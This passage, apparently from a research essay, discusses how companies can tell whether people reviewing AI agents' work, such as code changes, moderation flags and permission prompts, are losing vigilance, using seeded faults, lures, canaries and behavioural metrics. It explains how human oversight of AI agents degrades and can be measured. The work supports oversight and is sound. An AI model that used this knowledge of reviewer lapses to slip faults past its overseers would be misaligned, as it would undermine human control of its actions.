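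To withhold results, the company has to remove an approved fault before it does any harm, and somebody has to respond believably when the reviewer objects to a seeded one. If she learned immediately that the fault was planted, she might take her other objections less seriously. In their study of TIP data, Buser and colleagues mention a related danger, that a screener may assume a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing.

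### Cheaper warning signs

Many companies will want something simpler than a seeded test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several measures of how people behave while overseeing AI agents. These are useful for deciding when to investigate, but none can show on its own whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or shifted their threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. Very short reviews are good evidence of lapses, since nobody can read 60 changed lines of code in two seconds. Moderately shorter reviews are ambiguous, because the English mammogram readers sped up by about a quarter over a session with no loss of sensitivity. Review time is also weak evidence of whether sensitivity or the threshold has changed.

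A falling rate of disagreement with the agent is weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could indicate growing acquiescence rather than a better agent, but it is the same thing as a rising approval rate and has the same possible causes. Sending a random sample of outputs to a second reviewer who has not seen the first decision helps a little. If the first reviewer approves more and more outputs that the second rejects, a better agent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison still doesn't show which reviewer has changed, or how.

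Another proposal is to track whether reviewers seek more information when the stakes rise. This seems more promising because it measures how reviewers look separately from how they judge. A reviewer with a higher threshold may still open the linked files before a risky change, while one who is lapsing will not. Comparing risky and routine items from the same week also accounts for experienced reviewers needing to look up less. But a reviewer who opens every file and still misses the fault could have lost sensitivity or raised her threshold.

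Long streaks of approvals are often due to chance. If a reviewer approves 97% of outputs, the chance that any given 50 in a row will all be approvals is 22%. Long streaks suggest something other than chance if they occur more often than her overall approval rate predicts. Such an excess would fit lapses that come in stretches, but also a threshold for flagging outputs that rises during the day, or a batch of unusually good outputs.

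Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, and responding to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. They regard a missed canary as direct evidence of degraded judgment. But a reviewer with a steady hit rate of 70% misses three in ten even when their judgment hasn't declined, so a single miss should not trigger any of these responses. Without lures, even a long series of misses would not show whether the reviewer had lost sensitivity or shifted their threshold.

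They also propose checking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. This would be worth recording alongside a seeded test, because a change in how faults look could lower the hit rate on natural faults even if the reviewer has not changed.

All of these measures are forms of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may change their behaviour to improve the number being measured. A reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review time can leave a page open while she does something else. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what planted images look like. A company that wants accurate measurements should tell reviewers that seeding takes place and keep individual results away from whoever sets their pay.

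### Adapting the design

The three kinds of queue need different faults and safeguards, and each has its own main difficulty.

| Queue | Seeded fault | Lure | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | A past bug put back into an agent's change | The repaired change, with unusual but correct code | Block the merge until someone removes the bug | Most people review too few changes, so the company has to pool many reviewers |
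| Content moderation | A wrong flag on a harmless post | A correct flag on a post that looks harmless | Use copies of old posts, so that no decision affects a live one | The policy may change, so use only posts that get the same answer under every version |
| Agent permission prompts | A dangerous command shown in place of the real one | An alarming but harmless command, such as deleting a temporary folder | Make sure the displayed command can never run | Refusals of harmless commands are rare, and many developers switch the prompts off |
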